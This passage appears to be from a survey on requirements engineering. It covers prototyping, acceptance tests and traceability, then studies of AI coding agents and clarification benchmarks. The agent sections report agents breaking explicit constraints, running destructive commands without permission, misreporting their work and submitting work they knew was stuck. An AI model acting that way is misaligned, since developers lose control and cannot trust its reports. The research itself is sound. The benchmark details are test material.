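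The advantage varied widely by question. Students with tables did far better on four of the six questions. On the one about Tino D'amico, six out of eight answered correctly with tables and none out of seven without. The tables made almost no difference on the other two questions, and students with tables still got two fifths of their answers wrong overall. The main significance test somewhat overstates the certainty because it treats the 90 answers as independent, although each student gave six of them, but this hardly matters when the difference is 27 correct answers to eight.

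A bigger concern is that the researchers who supplied the tables had put the ambiguities there themselves, so they knew which examples would resolve them. The students also had no one to ask, and real developers usually do. The experiment therefore shows that the right example clears up an ambiguity, but it can't show that a client and a developer will choose the right example for an ambiguity neither has noticed. The shop's developer wrote tests, but she chose cases that fitted her own reading.

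Examples can also get too complicated. *Comparing Traditional and Web specific FIT Tables* (Marchetto and Ricca, 2008) used a questionnaire to compare tables for traditional software with tables for web applications. The traditional tables seemed useful, but the web tables gave developers no significant help, apparently because they were too complex. A shop owner who has to study a table to tell whether it's right will probably approve it without studying it.

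Acceptance tests should work best against vague requirements, and against a misread word if the client supplies the example. For example, the client might describe a late order that left on Tuesday, was due on Friday and is still in a depot on Saturday. This contradicts the developer's reading of "delivery date", by which the order was on time. A test can also reveal a changed requirement if someone updates it. If the client later decides to leave carrier delays to the carrier, this example becomes wrong, and an outdated test will still require the old behavior.

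### Showing the client something that runs

A prototype is an incomplete early version of a product. Developers build it quickly, let the client or some users try it to see what they would be getting, note what surprises them, and then either throw it away or turn it into the finished product. *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984) compared this with writing specifications first. Seven student teams at the University of California, Los Angeles, had ten weeks to build the same program for estimating the cost of software projects.

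Four teams had to present a requirements specification in week three and a design in week six. The other three skipped both documents but had to demonstrate a prototype in week five. The course leaders gave feedback on everything and rated the finished programs from 0 to 10.

In 1990, in Aalborg, Denmark, Lars Mathiassen and Jan Stage gave the same task to two more student teams, who used a mixture of specifications and prototypes. *Prototyping and Specifying* (Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage, 1995) reports the averages for all three approaches.

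| | Specifying (4 teams) | Prototyping (3 teams) | Mixed (2 teams, Aalborg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 | 4,786 |
| Working hours per team | 584 | 325 | 743 |
| Functionality | 6.1 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Robustness | 5.1 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Ease of use | 3.3 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Ease of learning | 3.7 | 4.9 | 6.0 |

The prototyping teams in Los Angeles wrote 39% less code in 44% less time than the specifying teams. Their programs did less and crashed more easily, but people found them easier to learn and use. The ratings for these four qualities added up to just over 18 points for both approaches.

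The prototyping teams wrote less code, which is the result most relevant to gold plating. According to Kwan and Berry, when someone on a specifying team suggested a feature, the team would say it was just another sentence in the specification. A prototyping team would add it if there was time, because they had already built something and knew how much work a feature took. This fits the robot experiment, in which students who had seen how long past features took chose fewer unneeded ones. But the prototyped programs were also rated lower for functionality, so some of the missing code may have been for features that users wanted.

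The comparison wasn't quite fair, either. Three of the four specifying teams had three members, while two of the three prototyping teams had only two. Per person, the prototyping students worked about 139 hours and the specifying students about 212, which narrows the gap from 44% to 34%. The specifying teams spent part of that time on documents that the others didn't have to write. The prototyping teams were also more experienced. Their members averaged 53 months of programming experience, compared with 36 for the specifying teams. In Pascal, the language most relevant to the task, they averaged 18 months, compared with seven. With only seven teams, differences like these could account for a good part of the result.

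The Aalborg teams had the highest ratings on every measure, but they also had better tools, fewer other courses and a personal interest in the experiment. Two of the three people who rated their programs were their own supervisors. The Aalborg teams also wrote the most code, so a prototype doesn't automatically keep a program small. Mathiassen and colleagues warn against comparing the absolute scores and rely more on how evenly each team scored across the measures. The mixed teams had no glaring weakness, while each pure approach had one.

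For misreadings, the trial's most important limitation is that the students had no client with a need of his own. The formulas came from a published book, and the main open question was what the screens should look like. The trial can show that prototypes improve an interface, but it cannot show whether they reveal that a client and a developer mean different things by the same word.

In *Specifying and Prototyping* (1984), Daniel Berry and Jeannette Wing offer a simpler explanation for the success of both specifications and prototypes. They point out that a team that starts with either one is thinking the problem through carefully for the second time when it builds the real program. They suggest that this may matter more than which of the two it did. If they are right, a developer who can't reach her client still gains something by making a rough version. But thinking twice won't help her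 catch an email that goes out on the wrong date if she has no reason to doubt the date.

Field data on prototypes is mostly positive but comes from weaker study designs. Kwan and Berry summarise two surveys by Alan MacCormack and colleagues. In the first, covering 29 products from 17 companies that made internet software, 14 industry observers tended to rate products higher if they had reached customers earlier in development. In the second, covering 29 other projects, early prototypes were associated with higher productivity and fewer defects reported by customers. A complete specification was also associated with higher productivity, but not once the researchers controlled for other practices. The companies supplied these figures themselves, sometimes from memory, and a well-run company is likely to use several good practices at once, which makes the effect of any one of them hard to isolate.

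### Watching users at work

A demonstration is a weak check because the developer clicks on the things that work and the client nods. In a usability test, the user attempts a realistic task without help while the developer watches silently. The task usually comes from a scenario, a short story about someone doing their job with the system. For the shop, it might be, "Mrs Jansen calls on Saturday because the present she ordered for Friday hasn't come. Find out whether we've told her."

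*Preventing Requirement Defects* (2001), by Søren Lauesen and Otto Vinter, reports one of the few trials that began with a company's real defects. The company was Brüel & Kjær, a Danish maker of instruments for measuring sound and vibration. Lauesen and Vinter went through the defect reports for a finished product, picked out those related to requirements, and estimated how many of these defects each of a long list of techniques would have prevented. Scenarios and usability tests of early prototypes did well in these estimates, so a team used them on its next product.

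The new product had about 70% fewer usability problems per screen than its predecessor, and it sold well. But this was a single project with an enthusiastic team and no control group, and the researchers helped introduce the techniques they were evaluating. As in the UCLA experiment, the defects that the techniques prevented were mostly about whether users could work with the product.

This is also the practice most likely to uncover an unstated requirement. In the scenario, the shop's assistant looks up Mrs Jansen and finds that she has opted out of all mail. He asks whether she should have received a message, so somebody has to decide. The developer learns about the opt-outs without having known to ask, because a user was looking at real customers. But she has to build something first, and each session takes users away from their other work.

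### Finding code that has no requirement

All of these practices start from what the client wants, so they can easily miss what the developer added. Traceability can reveal these additions. If the developer has recorded which requirement each piece of code serves, someone can later list the requirements with no code, which are omissions, and the code with no recorded requirement, which is gold plating, necessary support work or code that meets a requirement nobody wrote down.

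The best trial is *Do Developers Benefit from Requirements Traceability When Evolving and Maintaining a Software System?* (2015) by Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed. They had 71 people do maintenance tasks on two existing programs. For half of the tasks, participants could see links between the requirements and the code. With the links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

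For a controlled experiment in this field, that is a large sample and a clear result. But it concerns developers looking for the right place to make a change. Nobody asked the participants to look for code without a requirement, so the argument for using traceability against gold plating is sound as far as it goes but isn't backed by a trial. The participants also received the links ready-made. On a real project, someone has to create them and keep them up to date, and many teams stop doing so when a deadline approaches.

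The links depend on the honesty of the person who makes them. The shop's developer could link her dashboard to "Send customers a reminder when their order is late", arguing that it shows late orders. To catch this, a colleague checking the links would have to ask what would go wrong without the dashboard. Traceability doesn't catch misreadings, because code that implements the wrong meaning of "late" would still be linked to the right sentence.

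### Reviews of the wider evidence

Two systematic reviews cover the techniques more broadly, and neither strongly supports any one of them. *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (2006), by Alan Davis and colleagues, combined the results of empirical studies on how best to find out what clients need. Interviews, preferably with prepared questions, were among the most effective methods and tended to work better than more elaborate ones, such as having people sort cards or think aloud. The studies did not show that prototypes and similar aids significantly improved elicitation, and the analyst's experience did not seem to matter either.

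The finding on prototypes doesn't quite contradict the trials above, because the reviewed studies mostly measured how much information an analyst collected, whereas the UCLA experiment and the Danish project evaluated finished programs. Seeing a prototype may not lead a client to mention more needs than good questions would, but it may still lead him to object to a confusing screen.

In *A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success* (2015), Muneera Bano and Didar Zowghi reviewed 87 studies of user involvement. Involving users contributed to success in 52 of them, had a negative effect in 12, and had an unclear effect in 23. That 60% is lower than one would expect from surveys, in which practitioners regularly rank user involvement near the top of the factors in success. Involvement can mean anything from a seat on a committee to an afternoon with a prototype,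 and these are unlikely to help equally.

The best practice for a team depends on which fault it worries about most and how much of the client's time it can get. The faults in the second column of the table below are inferred partly from how each practice works, because most of the trials did not distinguish between faults.

| Practice | Faults it is likely to catch | Strength of the evidence | Client's time |
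|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection with assigned perspectives | Vague requirements; unstated ones that leave a trace in the document; some over-requirement | Moderate: controlled trials with professionals, but mixed replications | Low: answers to the readers' questions |
| Restatement or implementation proposal | Misreadings, vague requirements, planned gold plating | Weak: industrial cases without a comparison | Low for a short message, high for repeated rounds |
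| Acceptance tests as examples | Vague requirements; misreadings if the client supplies the example; changes if someone updates the tests | Moderate: large effect, but small student trials with ready-made examples | Medium: choosing and checking cases |
| Prototype shown to the client | Misreadings and vague requirements that are visible on screen; changed needs, if repeated | Moderate for ease of use, weak for misreadings | Medium: one session per version |
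| Scenarios and usability tests | Unstated requirements, misreadings | Weak to moderate: one company's before-and-after comparison | High: sessions with several users |
| Traceability | Gold plating, omitted requirements | Good for maintenance work, untested for gold plating | Very low: decisions about unexplained code |

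## What session logs show about AI coding agents

A coding agent's session log contains the developer's request, the agent's replies and commands, and the developer's complaints. In these sessions the developer is in the client's position and the agent is the builder. Researchers can use the log to find the exact sentence where a misunderstanding arose, whereas a conversation between a human developer and a client often leaves no record.

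### Finding misunderstandings in a log

Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, using logs that the developers had made public themselves. About 60% of the sessions took place inside a code editor and the rest at the command line, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks.

The researchers used an AI model, GPT-5.4, to read each session in full and pick out episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, with quotations as evidence. This first pass produced 29,896 episodes, many of them wrong. In a sample of 100, the researchers found that the model sometimes flagged agent behaviour the developer hadn't minded. It also flagged faults that couldn't be confirmed from the log, such as a missing edit that might have been made outside the chat. In a second pass, the model checked each claim against its quoted evidence and removed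 nearly half, leaving 16,118 episodes.

Two experts reviewed 200 of these episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. The model's labels for the episodes are less reliable, especially for causes. In a test on 100 episodes, they matched the experts' final labels 84% of the time for the form of the problem and 72% of the time for the cause. The experts had initially agreed with each other on the cause in only 65% of cases.

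### What developers objected to

An episode can have more than one label, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
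| Misdiagnosed the state of the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Issued a malformed command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

In the largest group, the developer had stated a limit and the agent broke it, for instance by turning a minimal database change into a full migration workflow. In a few cases the agent ran destructive commands without permission. Tang and colleagues attribute 74% of the violations in this group to the agent simply not following an instruction it had clearly received. None of the five faults from the shop fits this group very well. The nearest human case is the Mars Climate Orbiter, where the specification required metric units and the program used other units.

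Misreadings come second, and in 44.10% of them the developer had left an important gap in the request, which the agent filled with a plausible guess. This group includes both vague and unstated requirements because the labels don't separate them. The model labeled the rest with another cause or couldn't determine one. More complete requests might therefore have prevented many misreadings, but probably not most.

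Going beyond the request most closely matches gold plating, but the motive is often different. In one session a developer asked, "why is slide 2 showing landscape". The agent treated the question as a complaint and changed the presentation's format, but the developer wanted every slide in landscape. Of the episodes in which an agent went beyond the request, 39.29% also involved a misreading, compared with 27% of episodes overall. The shop's developer knew that nobody had asked for her dashboard. But when an agent mistakes a question for an order, the extra work appears to have been requested, so a rule against unrequested work may not stop it.

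### "Could we paginate?"

The pagination example shows an ordinary misreading. A developer was building a page of trending memes and asked, "could we paginate?" The agent replied that it would add pagination and make the page scrollable. It then built infinite scroll, in which more memes appear as the user scrolls down. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent answered that this wasn't necessary because the page already had "infinite scroll pagination".

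The agent restated the request before building, but it repeated the developer's word, just as the shop's developer might have repeated "delivery date". The only clue to the misreading was "scrollable", and the agent started work without waiting for an answer. A human web designer could easily have made the same choice.

The developer noticed this misreading quickly because it was visible on the screen. If the agent had instead misunderstood which memes count as trending, the page would still have shown a believable list, and the developer might never have complained.

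### Who puts it right

Most episodes did little lasting harm. In 90.50% of them, the developer lost only effort and trust. The conversation showed a resolution in 9.33% of episodes. Of those resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back in 91.49%, the agent corrected itself in 3%, and the developer took over in the rest.

Tang and colleagues conclude that safety depends on developers continuing to watch the agents. That may be true, but the 91.49% is weak evidence for it. An episode entered the data only if the developer objected, so the data usually leave out cases where an agent spotted its own mistake first, and the figure can't be used to estimate how often agents correct themselves.

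Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell significantly. Violated constraints and misreported work made up a growing share of the episodes, while the shares of overreach, faulty code and wrong diagnoses shrank. The share of misread intent showed no consistent trend. Because episodes became less frequent overall, the growing share of violated constraints doesn't necessarily mean that there were more violations. Both the agents and the way people used them also changed during those months.

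Complaints on Reddit moved in the opposite direction. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) classified 6,623 failures reported from January 2025 to June 2026. The share about agents departing from instructions, plans or expected procedures fell from 31% to 21%, while the shares about wasted time and money and about agents stopping too early rose. People choose what to post about, and the researchers found no correlation between how often a failure was reported on Reddit and how many of the users they surveyed had experienced it. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on the trend in the session logs.

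### Misreadings that nobody noticed

A search for objections misses every misreading that nobody objected to. Sometimes the developer sees the mistake and fixes it in the editor without comment. It is more worrying when the developer accepts the wrong program without realising it, as the shop's developer did with her own tests. The 93% precision doesn't measure how common this is. Two people also rated how completely the model had captured the episodes in 30 sessions, and gave it 1.77 out of 2 on average, but they read the same logs and looked for the same visible objections.

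An agent's account of its work can hide the problem. In 28% of the episodes with misreported work, the agent had also violated a constraint, typically by declaring a condition met when it wasn't. Tests the agent wrote may not help either, because the developer then has to check whether they capture what was wanted, as Wang, Yang and colleagues point out in *Position* (2026).

The failures people overlook may also be the more serious ones. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of agent failures for severity and for how easy they would be to notice. Across 23 kinds of failure, the correlation between the two ratings was -0.61, so users generally expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and about half of the ratings came from people who had never experienced that failure. Users may also consider a failure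 more serious because it is hidden. The 23 kinds include ignored instructions and work outside the task, but they don't include misread requests as a separate kind.

### SWE-chat: frequent corrections, mostly good results

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to the code as well as the conversation. Its logs come from Entire.io, a tool that links each session to the code the developer eventually committed (saved to the project's history). The September 2026 release has almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories. Tang and colleagues used 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat, so the two studies partly describe the same developers.

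An AI model rated the success of each session from 0 to 100. The average score was 73, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. Human raters gave slightly higher scores on a sample of 100. Yet in sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent and the most common one in the data, developers interrupted or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. These results are compatible because a developer's repeated corrections can be the reason a session ends well. Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns.

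The 50.2% includes bug reports and corrections in which the developer supplied missing information, so it is not a rate of misreadings. Tang and colleagues found only about one episode for every 20 developer messages in their command-line sessions, most of which came from SWE-chat. They combined related objections into a single episode and dropped those with weak evidence. The roughly tenfold difference between the two counts shows how much the result depends on what a researcher counts as a breakdown.

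Developers interrupted especially often when an agent had just finished a plan, which some agents can draw up before they edit any code. Finishing a plan was the agent's last action in 14.7% of the interrupted turns, although it makes up only 0.1% of all the agents' actions. Developers apparently treat the plan as a restatement of their requirements and object before the agent starts to build.

Requirements that changed midway were a smaller factor. The model classed the developer as redirecting the goal in less than a tenth of sessions. Changing requirements cause more trouble in human projects, but clients in those projects also have months to change their minds.

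Of the code the agents wrote, 59.4% survived into a commit. Developers deleted most of the rest. In the April release, only 44.3% had survived. Better agents may explain some of the improvement, but the sample also changed. The number of repositories more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of the sessions dropped from 85% to 69%.

A developer may want a rough draft and then throw it away, so deleted code isn't necessarily a sign of a misunderstanding. Code can also survive when the agent misunderstood the request. In sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the committed code, 65% of its output survived, but Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that this could be due to better code or less careful developers.

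The average success rating is probably too high, because a developer who abandons an agent's work entirely never commits the log. If this happened in 20% of all sessions and each deserved a zero, the average would be 59 instead of 73. About 16% of the sessions also come from Entire.io's own repository, whose developers are unusually experienced with this kind of tool.

### Rejected pull requests

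Agents also send their work to people who may not have asked for it. On GitHub, the main website for sharing code, a contributor submits a change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge or reject it. A rejection can show that an agent built the wrong thing, but only if someone explains why the change was rejected.

Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, sampled 600 rejected pull requests by five agents, of which 562 were still accessible. In 228 cases, no human had meaningfully responded. Another 142 duplicated existing work, and 99 failed the project's automated checks. Another 24 contained features that the maintainers didn't want. In seven, the description showed that the agent had misunderstood the task, and in nine the agent ignored or misunderstood a reviewer's instructions. Another 19 were incorrect, a category that includes code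 that solved the wrong problem. These last four groups make up about a tenth of the 562.

Even that tenth is uncertain, because one of the examples of an unwanted feature is a maintainer's complaint that there was too much to review, which is an objection to the size of the change. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) has a separate category for changes based on a wrong understanding of the requirements, but calls it "ambiguity", even though clearly worded requirements can also be misunderstood.

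The larger problem is that reviewers often leave no visible reason or feedback. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7% of 353 rejections and an organisational reason, such as a duplicate or inactivity, in 31.2%. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. Among 364 merged pull requests, 79.1% showed no sign of feedback or correction. The agents may have understood those tasks, or the reviewers may not have checked the work closely.

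Maintainers often reject pull requests without explanation, whether agents or people wrote them. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared 545 rejected pull requests by agents with 109 by humans. Maintainers gave no explanation for 69.0% of the agents' and 62.4% of the humans'. The researchers stress that seven reasons for rejection, including excessive size, appeared only among the agents' pull requests. But only eight of the 545 were rejected for size, and at that rate one would expect fewer than two among the 109, so the absence of such rejections there could be chance. None of the study's categories covers misread requests.

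When developers do step in, they usually ask for little. In *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026), pull requests with human intervention had a median of two interventions, although some had as many as 25. Most were focused suggestions or fixes. The study recommends that developers describe the task in more detail at the start.

A reviewer who trusts the agent's description can also miss unrequested additions. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026), 22.0% of the mismatches between description and code were cases where the description left out significant changes. In another 45.4%, it described changes the agent had never made.

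### Instructions against gold plating

The companies and volunteers who build coding agents evidently know that agents add things users didn't ask for. Every agent has a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that its makers supply along with the user's request. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven agent systems and found instructions against unrequested additions in six of them.

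Six coding agents have rules that limit unrequested work. Claude Code's prompt forbids features, refactoring and "improvements" beyond the request. Mistral Vibe's includes the line "When fixing X, leave Y alone." Hermes forbids incidental refactoring and renaming. The rules for OpenCode and OpenHands are narrower and concern unnecessary files or duplicate versions of a file. OpenAI's Codex prompt for GPT-5.2 told the agent not to fix unrelated bugs. Pi deliberately leaves such policies to its users.

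Barbaste and colleagues find it striking that the prompts of six independently developed systems all guard against the same failure. This agreement is good evidence that the problem is real, since makers have little reason to forbid something that never happens. But the six prompts aren't entirely separate evidence, because the researchers also show that makers copy each other's designs, and that Codex's makers copied part of Claude Code's vocabulary word for word. We also can't tell from the prompts how often agents overreach or whether the instructions work. For example, OpenCode's prompt states that an edit will fail if the model hasn't read the file first, but the researchers found nothing in the code that enforces this.

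The line about unrelated bugs is missing from the later Codex prompt for GPT-5.4, and the prompts for the GPT-5.6 models contain no instruction against gold plating. Barbaste and colleagues suggest that makers remove such rules once the models have learned to follow them without being told. The falling share of overreach in the session logs fits this idea, but nobody has shown that one explains the other. Only 517 of the sessions Tang and colleagues studied used Codex, too few to say much about any one version.

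A shorter prompt may sometimes be better, since a strict ban on additions would also rule out useful ones like the shop's opt-out check.

### How this compares with human projects

Gaps in a request cause trouble for both human developers and agents, who tend to fill them with something plausible. Overreach is a minor complaint in the session logs, as gold plating is in most surveys of practitioners. The obvious difference is violated constraints, which are the most common complaint about agents but hardly appear in those surveys. Human developers may be better at obeying plain instructions, or the surveys may not have covered violated constraints. NaPiRE, for example, used a ready-made list of requirements problems.

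The percentages are not directly comparable. The 26.95% for misread intent is a share of the episodes in which a developer objected during a chat. Basili and Perricone's 48% for incorrect or misinterpreted requirements is a share of the errors recorded in a program, and the NaPiRE figures are counts of companies' opinions. An episode with an agent may take one message to resolve, while a recorded defect may have taken days. In a human team, a developer would ask a colleague how to get to the next page, and nobody would record the question.

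The clients also differ, since a developer who uses an agent can usually read the code and sees the result within minutes, while the shop owner can't read code and waits for weeks. If the shop's developer asked an agent for reminders about unshipped orders, the agent might build them perfectly. The log would show a successful session, but the owner would still get angry calls about parcels that had shipped but were stuck in a depot.

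*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared more than 33,000 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by humans. Among the functions and other named pieces of code that were later removed, those added by agents lasted a median of 3 days, compared with 34 days for those added by humans. Wang and colleagues show that agents' solutions to a standard set of programming problems are consistently longer than the reference solutions. Both results could mean that agents write a lot of unnecessary code, but teams that work quickly may also remove code soon after adding it, and a long solution may just be clumsy.

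*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) allows a closer comparison because it covers agents and humans in the same repositories. Reviewers sometimes point out existing code that the contributor should have used or followed, which is often an unwritten requirement. They did so in at least 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, and more often in larger repositories. The rate rose similarly with repository size for humans' pull requests, so newcomers of either kind may have more to miss in a big project. But many of the agents' pull requests came from the accounts of developers who knew the project well and could have corrected the work before anyone else saw it. None of these studies gave humans and agents the same request and counted how often each misread it.

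## Tests of whether agents ask and whether asking helps

Session logs show that coding agents seldom ask questions, but not what would have happened if they had asked more. Researchers study this with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. They leave some requirements out of a task and give the full list to a second AI model, which plays the client. The agent can question this client, and the researchers check which missing requirements the agent found and whether its program works.

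### Noticing that something is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real problem reports from open-source projects. Human reviewers had judged every report complete enough to work from. An AI model shortened each one, mostly by removing code snippets and error messages. An agent then received either the full or the shortened version at random and could ask the client about it. An agent would score 100% if it asked about every shortened report and no full one, and 50% if it never asked.

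Claude Sonnet 4 scored 74% when its instructions allowed questions, and 89% when they called questions critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder, which programs about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, never asked a question, whatever its instructions. Llama 3.1 70B, given the strongest instructions, asked questions about 93% of the complete reports. So an instruction can make an agent ask more without making it better at recognising when it needs to.

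These models are old, and the test counted only questions from an agent's first three turns, so an agent that read the code first and asked later would have counted as silent. But *CONTRA* (2026), which tested agents built on newer models such as GPT-5.5, reports that agents still often miss necessary questions when they decide for themselves whether to ask. The paper's method, which looks for questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour, found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code or OpenHands did with the same model.

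Agents can ask when a gap is obvious. In *AM-Bench* (2026), an agent given an incomplete request to filter bank transactions asked which company to look for and where to save the result. Many gaps are less obvious and turn up only during the work. For example, an agent won't know that a shop's customer database has a column for opt-outs until it opens the database.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 tasks around gaps of this kind, half of them changes to existing software and half database queries. The tasks contained 1,131 gaps, of which 42% were missing facts, 36% were vague requests and 22% were contradictions. One query concerned "quick pit stops" in motor racing without defining "quick". Agents could ask a simulated human questions. The simulated human gave the missing information if a question concerned one of the gaps and otherwise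 replied "irrelevant question".

An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so the researchers scored agents on both recall and precision. Recall R is the share of gaps the agent resolved, and precision P is the share of its questions that concerned a real gap. The combined score is 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, of which four are relevant, has a recall of 80% but a combined score of 14.5%.

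The pass rates below count a task as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Queries: passed with full information | Queries: passed when it had to ask | Queries: gaps resolved | Software: passed with full information | Software: passed when it had to ask | Software: gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
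| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

These results look very poor partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. They rejected any gap that an agent could have guessed or looked up, and kept a task only if models almost never passed it without asking. A task had about four gaps, and an agent had to resolve all of them. Everyday requests have many gaps that a sensible guess will fill, so the table shows how agents handle hard gaps, not how often ordinary requests go wrong.

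The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed a gap and went ahead on a wrong assumption, while Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. Noticing a problem and asking about it are evidently separate skills, and both may be trainable. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for each useful question and penalised it for each useless one. The model got better at asking and passed more tasks, even in the half of the benchmark it had not trained on, though they tested it on only 30 tasks from each half.

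Vague words may be harder to notice than missing information. For *ClarEval* (2026), Li, Wu and Chang made 750 small programming problems unclear by removing the goal, removing a constraint or replacing a precise term with a vague one. The best model, GPT5-Coder, identified 66% of the missing constraints in its first reply and 95% by the end of a scripted conversation. But the eleven agents tested struggled with the vague terms, much as the shop's developer did with "late".

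### Real jobs and a simulated client

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of asking. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Each client had paid at least $4,000 in total. GPT-6 Astra read the original request and the messages between client and freelancer, and picked out 512 requirements that mattered for the finished product, about five per job. Two reviewers with industry experience checked the tasks for consistency.

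The agent receives an incomplete request and some files to start from. It can inspect the files and question the client without limit, but it can't start building until it declares that it has finished asking questions. The simulated client has all the requirements, answers questions and corrects wrong proposals, so the agent can also check its understanding by restating it. If the agent asks for the whole specification, the client asks it to be more specific. Another AI model checks each of the client's replies before the agent sees it.

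The researchers then copy the conversation into two runs. In one, the agent builds the software without further contact, and a job counts as passed only if the software passes every acceptance test. In the other, the agent builds nothing and answers a question about each requirement. The researchers keep the runs apart because the builder would otherwise learn from a question such as "Which cancellations qualify for a refund?" that refunds need a rule.

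Nine models passed between 39% (GLM-5.3 Flash) and 67% (GPT-6 Astra) of the jobs. With 100 jobs, each score is uncertain by about nine points either way, so models with similar scores may well be equally good. GPT-6 Astra helped write the questions, tests and reference solutions, which could have given it an advantage.

To find out how much the questions helped, Li and colleagues gave two of the models the same 100 jobs under two further conditions, one with no client contact and one with the complete requirements from the start.

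| | No client contact | After asking | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna: jobs passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna: single requirements met | 37.5% | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash: jobs passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash: single requirements met | 36.0% | 77.8% | 91.1% |

For GPT-5.6 Luna, the missing requirements lowered the score by 75 − 6 = 69 points, and asking recovered 49 − 6 = 43 of them, or 62%. For GLM-5.3 Flash, asking recovered 52%. Counted by individual requirements, asking recovered 81% for Luna and 76% for Flash. The first two percentages are lower because missing one requirement out of five fails the whole job. A real client might still pay for software that does four of the five things he needs and ask for the fifth afterwards.

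These gains are far too large to be chance, but the 6% probably exaggerates how little an agent understands without a client. The acceptance tests run each program in a fixed way, with particular inputs and outputs, and the agent's instructions tell it to ask about such details. An agent that built the right thing but gave an output a different name would fail, though a human client might never notice. So some of the 43 points come from agreeing on technical details rather than from better understanding the client's needs.

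### What still goes wrong after the client has answered

The largest loss came from agents ending their questions too early. They could ask as many as they wanted, but when they stopped, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. The agents met far more requirements than the client had fully disclosed because they could work out some of the rest from the files.

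Two smaller faults remained even where the agent had the information or could explain the requirement.

| Model | Jobs passed | Understanding score | Fully disclosed requirements answered wrongly | All requirements explained correctly but built wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | 3.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | 4.9% | 6.8% |
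| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% | 5.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | 2.9% | 7.8% |

The fourth column is the closest thing in this research to a count of misreadings. Although the client had stated the requirement in full, the agent gave a wrong answer about it in 2.8% to 6.4% of cases. Another 2.4% to 14.9% of answers were correct but left out something important. Even an error rate of a few percent per requirement adds up over a job with five requirements.

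The last column has a different denominator, all 512 requirements. For 6.1% to 7.8% of them, the agent explained the requirement correctly but the software failed the test. In one job, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that malformed historical data should cause an error and that a valid but empty history should give an empty result. But its program first converted the input to a list, which turned one kind of malformed data into a valid empty list and prevented the error.

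That was an ordinary programming mistake, but other cases in the column may not be. One agent explained the requirement and another built it, in separate runs from the same conversation, so the second could have read the conversation differently. The second agent also never saw the question, which might have reminded it of a rule it overlooked.

This type of fault was the most common one left for the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra. Its software failed the tests for about 11% of all requirements, and in roughly two thirds of those cases the model had explained the requirement correctly in its other run. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the share was only a third. A client working with the best agents should therefore test the finished program even if the agent has explained the whole job perfectly.

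### Which information makes the difference

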